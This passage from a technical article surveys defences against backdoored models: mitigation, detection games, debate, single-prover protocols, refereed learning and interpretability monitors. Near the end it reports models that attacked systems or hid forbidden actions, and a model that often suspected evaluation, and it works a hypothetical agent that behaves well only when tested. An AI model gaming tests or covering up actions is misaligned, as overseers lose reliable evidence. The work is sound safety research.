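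Each query on its own is a uniform random draw, so Eve could spoil a large share of the answers only by making the model inaccurate overall. A minority of bad answers doesn't affect the median. Choosing x′ evenly along the line wouldn't make the queries uniform, because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In a 1,000-dimensional ball centred on x*, a typical random point is about 99.9% of the way to the edge.

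This geometry also makes the method sensitive to small errors. With n input variables, the two points usually lie near the far end of the line, separated by about 1/n of its length, so extending the line back to x* magnifies any error in their labels about n-fold. The method guarantees a final error of at most δ only if the suspect model is within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs, and the true labels follow a linear function just as closely. For 1,000 input variables and a tolerance of δ = 1, δ/(20n) is 0.00005.

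The mitigator uses no labelled examples, and the number of queries it makes doesn't grow with n. Learning a linear function from scratch takes on the order of n labelled examples, or about a thousand here. But the buyer still has to test the suspect model's accuracy, and confirming that at most 1% of its predictions are off takes about 300 labelled examples, even if none of the predictions tested is off. The saving in labelled examples is therefore modest at n = 1,000 and grows with n.

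Eve can still choose where the prediction falls within the margin of ±δ. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues improve on this when the noise in the true labels is random rather than malicious. The mitigator compares the suspect model with labelled examples, estimates the bias Eve introduced and subtracts it, so its predictions are correct on average. The errors then grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. For n = 1,000, that is about 500 instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

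The same approach works for polynomials of degree d. The mitigator picks d + 1 points on the line instead of two and fits a polynomial through them. It again needs no labelled examples, whereas the number needed for learning grows at least as fast as n, the number of variables, raised to a power proportional to d. But errors grow by a factor of roughly (nd²)^d, which is 16 million for a quadratic in 1,000 variables, even before constant factors are included.

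Some growth of this kind is unavoidable if the buyer wants the true value at x*. On a ball of radius 1, the function 1 − |x|², where |x| is the distance from the centre, equals 1 at the centre, but in high dimensions it is close to 0 almost everywhere else. A model that always outputs 0 is therefore accurate on nearly all inputs whether the true function is this one or 0, so the buyer can't tell from its answers which value is right at the centre.

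### Where removal cannot work

No mitigator can beat retraining for every population distribution. When the supplier is honest and the model is perfect, cleaning it amounts to learning the true labels with the help of queries. Vitaly Feldman proved in 2009 that queries save almost no data when the learner must work for any input distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore assume a known input distribution, which is uniform in all their constructions. Real tax filings are far from uniform, and nobody knows their exact distribution.

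Knowing the input distribution isn't enough if the labels have no structure. If a separate coin toss had fixed each input's label, the suspect model's answers on other inputs would give no information about the label of x*. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that a mitigator then has no real advantage over a learner that collects more random examples.

### Other defences

Randomised smoothing is an older defence that also needs only black-box access. It adds random noise to the input many times and takes the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common answer comes up with probability p, the smoothed answer stays the same within a radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) around the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is about 0.64. The formula appears in *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026),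 notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of Shafer's co-authors on the backdoor paper.

Smoothing doesn't require the labels to follow a simple formula, so it applies much more widely than Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues' method. But it queries the model only near x*. If Eve corrupts the whole neighbourhood of x*, the smoothed answer is still wrong. The model's average accuracy hardly changes, because the neighbourhood is a small part of the input space. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues likewise found that adding noise works only if the defender knows how large Eve's changes to the input can be.

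In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) ask whether a defender can tell that a particular input triggers a backdoor. In their game, the attacker chooses an input distribution and an original model, and the trigger is then picked at random. The attacker next produces a second model that answers differently on the trigger and differs from the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with a random input or the altered model with the trigger, and must say which.

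A defender with unlimited computing power can win with failure probability proportional to d·ε, where d is the VC dimension of the class that both models belong to. The defender labels a random sample using the suspect model, trains a new model on it and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Suppose d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million. A sample of 200,000 inputs has less than a 20% chance of including an altered one, but is large enough to train a new model that is wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

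Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with limited computing power can defend any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Defence can also take much less computation than learning. For a small decision tree with uniformly distributed inputs, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applies to an input before giving an answer, because a change that affects few inputs must involve a long path. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, because the attacker can hide the change by scrambling the circuit.

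In Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker picks the distribution but not the trigger, so the game doesn't cover a whitelist of Eve's friends. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker pick the input but not the distribution, and they also allow noisy labels. Their mitigator needs only black-box access, while Christiano and colleagues' defender sees the full description of the model. That defender also has a more demanding goal, since it must in effect work out what the original model would have answered, whereas a mitigator only has to give an answer that Eve could not influence.

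### Open problems and recent progress

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose two directions for future work. The first is to find broader families of distributions that are common in real data and have a suitable form of random self-reducibility. The second is to use information about how the suspect model works, either by assuming it is, for example, a neural network of a certain design or by reading its parameters. Feldman's theorem concerns queries, so it leaves open whether a defender who can read the parameters could do better.

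Related work suggests that a defender can benefit from doing extra computation after seeing the input. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study malicious inputs to honestly trained models rather than planted backdoors. They construct a task with many valid answers per input on which such a defender can resist attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. The task is artificial, and the proof relies on several strong cryptographic assumptions. A local mitigator also does its work after the input arrives, but the theorem doesn't show that such work can remove a backdoor.

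Alam and Saalmann list the questions that were still open in April 2026, including what mathematical structure mitigation needs, how well it would work in practice and whether one could combine it with smoothing. They also ask whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. If it were, a user could work out the right response to any prompt from a model's responses to other prompts that each look like random ordinary text.

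## How do these guarantees compare with debate and with interpretability?

Debate and interpretability are two other proposed ways to check AI systems that work with natural language. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal activity to learn how it arrives at its output.

### Debate

Debate checks one answer at a time, whereas PAC verification checks a model's average performance over a population. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for tasks that are too complicated for people to judge directly. They took the idea from interactive proofs, but the classical theorems about a single prover require a precise mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. A verifier can only ask a person a question and see the answer. The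 main single-prover theorems are false for computations that depend on such answers, but a second prover who argues the opposite side makes up for this.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a language model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost millions, so every passage must be right, but having experts read a whole contract for every training example would be far too expensive. In their simplest protocol, both debaters receive the same instructions for a task of T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. Debater A writes out the result of every step. Debater B names one step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong too, and B can find it by following the instructions itself. If A is honest, any step B names will pass. The amount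 of human judgement needed therefore doesn't grow with the length of the contract.

This version assumes that people always give the same answer to the same question. The main theorem allows for disagreement by treating each human answer as random. At each step, A states the probability of a "yes", and the two debaters jointly draw a random number that makes the answer "yes" with that probability. B can stop the debate at any step, and the judge then collects many human answers to that question. In an example about caffeine and learning, A leaves out a study and states a probability of 3/4 that a human rater would find a clear flaw in its methods. If B objects, A wins only if close to three-quarters of the raters find the flaw.

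The work required depends on how much small shifts in human opinion can change the final result. A computation has sensitivity K if changing the probability of "yes" by at most η on every question changes the probability of the final result by less than K·η. The judge needs on the order of K² human answers, and an honest debater needs on the order of K²·T·log T steps of computation. The honest side wins with probability at least 3/5, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and repeating the debate raises that probability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues formalised the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

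The number of human answers doesn't grow with T, but it is large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to a single question, because the judge checks A's probability to within 1/600. For some tasks K is also large. Suppose a plan succeeds only if a person would approve each of its 1,000 steps. If the chance of approval at every step falls from 99.9% to 99.8%, the chance that the whole plan passes falls from 37% to 14%. K is then at least 230 and K² more than 50,000, so asking about every step would take fewer answers.

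The theorem also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgement very accurately, and that a person with enough time could check the whole record of the computation. The second assumption rules out obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater splits a false claim into thousands of plausible smaller claims and hides the flaw among them. An honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that when debaters have unlimited computing power, a dishonest one can quickly produce an argument that would take an honest one exponential time to refute. Their protocol avoids this because an honest debater can carry out every step itself. They leave open whether debate can work for problems without a record that people could check.

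### Can one prover be enough?

Debate also assumes that the two systems are about equally capable and that one of them tells the truth. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this unrealistic and look for protocols with a single prover. No such protocol can cover every task, because if the result depends on every human answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

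Their first solution is for robust computations. A computation is ε-robust if its result stays the same when someone changes up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives. The most efficient protocol has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the computation and commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a short cryptographic fingerprint of it.
2. The prover gives a short proof that the list matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed result.
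3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to people.

For ε = 1%, the verifier asks 200 questions, however long the computation is. If more than 1% of the answers on the list are false, the verifier has less than a 14% chance of missing them all, and with 500 questions the chance is less than 1%. This protocol is secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues give other protocols that are secure against any prover, but there the verifier has to ask more questions when later questions depend on earlier answers.

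Without a second prover, the verifier may miss a rare but decisive flaw. If one bad clause in 10,000 makes a contract unacceptable, 200 random checks will find it only 2% of the time, while an opposing debater can point straight to it. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. That helps against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest prover could falsify just the answers about the bad clause. With five people per clause, it would need to falsify only three of the 50,000 answers.

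The second solution drops robustness and assumes instead that the source of answers is a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so the verifier needs to check just one random point. This works better for a database, which can be encoded as such a polynomial, than for human judgement, because the random point usually doesn't correspond to a question a person could answer. The proof also assumes that a certain lattice problem is hard, and the attacks of autumn 2026 have made assumptions of that type less secure. Chen and colleagues leave experiments to future work, including which realistic tasks are robust.

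### What a second prover adds to PAC verification

Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, apply the idea of competing provers to machine learning models. A learner has black-box access to two models, h₀ and h₁, and wants the one with the lower loss. Two provers help, and at least one of them is honest. In the main result for right-or-wrong labels, the learner's choice h satisfies, with high probability,

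L_D(h) ≤ (1 + ε)·min(L_D(h₀), L_D(h₁)).

The margin here is a proportion of the better model's loss, which matters when both models are very good. If one is wrong on 0.001% of inputs and the other on 0.002%, you would need roughly a million labelled examples to tell them apart by ordinary testing. In refereed learning, the learner looks up one correct label. Canetti and colleagues have in mind problems such as predicting how proteins interact, where getting a correct label can mean making the proteins and imaging them.

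The learner saves data by looking only at inputs on which the models disagree. These may be extremely rare, so it needs the provers' help to draw them at random, and it must be sure that neither prover has skewed the draw. This requires verifying sums over all 2^n inputs of n bits. One prover states the total and the totals for two halves of the inputs. If the overall total is false, at least one half's total must be false too, and the other prover points it out. They split that half again and repeat until, after n rounds, a single input is left, which the learner checks directly. For 100-bit inputs, 100 rounds are enough to expose a false sum of more than 10^30 terms.

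The provers then label a sample of these inputs, with a sample size proportional to 1 + 1/ε². If they disagree about an input, the learner looks up its label and from then on uses the labels of the prover who was right.

Canetti and colleagues compare their method with the query delegation of Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues. With one prover and an additive margin of η, the verifier needs on the order of 1/η labelled examples of its own. With a second prover, it needs only one query. With a purely proportional margin, a learner with one prover would need correct labels for almost all possible inputs.

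However, refereed learning identifies only the better of two models, both of which could be poor, whereas PAC verification compares a model with every member of a class, including models that nobody has built. Refereed learning also requires the learner to know the probability of any given input and be able to look up correct labels. Canetti and colleagues prove that without either of these, the learner needs at least about 1/η labelled examples.

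The honest prover may also need an enormous amount of computation. If it can only run the models, it may have to try about 2^n inputs to find where they differ. Even if it can read their code, the same protocol could decide whether a 3-SAT formula has a solution, so the prover can't always run in polynomial time unless 3-SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm. The October 2026 algorithm does not run in polynomial time. Canetti and colleagues give one efficient case, in which each model depends on only about log n of the input bits and everyone knows which ones.

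### Experiments with trained provers

The provers in these theorems follow fixed rules. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) instead train neural networks to act as provers and verifiers. They tried this on a toy problem about whether two graphs have the same structure, and on a task in which language models check whether code meets its specification. They describe PAC verification as closely related but hand-crafted, and suggest that such ideas will scale better if the verifier can learn how to question the prover. The drawback is that training usually lowers a verifier's average error on the examples it has seen, while soundness has to hold against every possible prover. Hammond and Adam-Day note that it would be preferable to minimise the worst-case error in safety-critical uses.

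They also summarise three other experiments from 2024. Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with two debating models than with a single adviser, but little better than they did alone. The models hadn't been trained to debate, which may explain the small gain. Arnesen and colleagues did train theirs, and the judge became more accurate in debates but not with a single adviser. Kirchner and colleagues trained a prover and a verifier over several rounds, and the verifier became harder to fool. These results are encouraging but dated, because today's models are far more capable at both honest and dishonest debate.

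Competing provers are also used commercially outside machine learning. According to Canetti and colleagues, a company uses an earlier protocol of this type for delegating computations, with financial rewards for providers who tell the truth.

### Looking inside the model

PAC verification treats a model as a box with inputs and outputs. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed instead to break a network down into understandable parts and explain how they produce its behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that the team now prioritises work that can help with safety within about 18 months. Explaining a network completely has proved difficult, and there has been more progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses these tools in monitors for its deployed models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary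 defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present one such tool, the J++ lens, as a preliminary result in *Circuits Updates*. It shows which concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers, including steps in its reasoning that don't appear in the output. Some researchers still seek fuller explanations. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) find that individual neurons have short descriptions and predictable behaviour, although many researchers had considered them too tangled to study directly. Describing each neuron is still far from proving something about the whole network.

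The need for such tools is growing because models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Inspection can reveal problems that nobody thought to specify. Anthropic's team has investigated models that attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions, and these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time. A buyer using PAC verification would have to include such behaviour in the loss beforehand. But an inspector who finds no problems hasn't proved that there are none, and a malicious maker can hide a backdoor even from someone who reads every parameter, at least in some simple models. The backdoor mitigators don't depend on how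 well a backdoor is hidden, but they protect only the stated predictions on the stated distribution.

| Approach | What the checker learns | What the checker needs | Main assumptions | Evidence on real models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification | The model's loss is close to the best in a class | A random sample and a prover | The sample comes from the population distribution | Theory for simple classes |
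| Backdoor mitigation | A prediction that the maker can barely influence | Black-box access | Known input distribution, simple labels, accurate model | Theory |
| Debate | One answer follows from the instructions | Human answers about one step | An honest debater, steps that people can check | Mixed results from 2024 |
| Single-prover protocols | One answer follows from the instructions | Human answers to a random selection of questions, or one query | Robust task or low-degree source of answers | Theory |
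| Refereed learning | Which of two models is better | One query and two provers | An honest prover, known input distribution | Theory |
| Interpretability | Clues to what the model represents | Access to the model's internals | The tools reflect what the model really computes | Monitors in use at Anthropic |

### What if there is no distribution to sample?

A serious objection to applying PAC verification to alignment is that it needs a population distribution and correct labels, which the behaviour that worries people may lack. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes AI agents that browse the internet, write and run code, and work with other agents on open-ended tasks. The situations an agent meets depend on its earlier actions, so replacing the model changes the inputs as well as the outputs. A request such as "reduce this hospital's waiting list" has no single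 correct answer to use as a label. The worst failures may also be very rare. Even with perfect labels, showing with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in a million tasks requires about three million tasks without a failure.

An evaluator can partly answer the objection by treating a whole task as one input. The evaluator draws tasks at random from real use, lets the agent finish each one, and asks a judge whether the agent did anything unauthorised. The starting tasks have a distribution even if the later situations depend on the agent, so the share of bad runs is a loss that the evaluator can estimate from a random sample. If an agent could always stay within its authority, the best possible loss is zero, so the evaluator needs no certificate of loss. Christ, Reichman and Shafer's work on bandits also replaces correct labels with payoffs, though an action in a bandit doesn't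 change the situations that follow.

The judge is the harder part, because people may be unable to tell whether a long series of actions was acceptable, and they can't label a type of harm that hasn't occurred to them. Debate could help with the first problem by directing the judge to the one action in dispute. But the debate theorems assume that the judge has instructions to check each step against, and an open-ended task may have none. Chen and colleagues list a closely related open problem, in which the verifier has no description of the desired computation. Interpretability has the most to offer on the second problem, because finding an unexpected concept inside the model may alert people to a harm they hadn't considered.

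The sample also has to resemble real use, and artificial tests often don't. According to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This makes good behaviour in such tests weaker evidence, though it doesn't prove that the model behaved differently. Suppose an agent behaves perfectly whenever it suspects a test and otherwise misbehaves in 1% of tasks. If it suspects 96% of the tests, only about 40 out of 1,000 can expose it, and there is a 67% chance that it behaves well in all 1,000. An evaluator who assumed that the tests resembled real use would then conclude that the failure rate was below about 0.3%.

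Drawing the sample from real tasks avoids this problem because the agent can't tell which tasks the evaluator will examine. The interactive Goldreich-Levin protocol works for a similar reason, because the prover can't tell which labels the verifier already knows. The verifier can produce convincing questions with almost no computation when it works with bit strings, but a realistic test of an agent may require real accounts, software and people, and a failure during the test can then do real damage.
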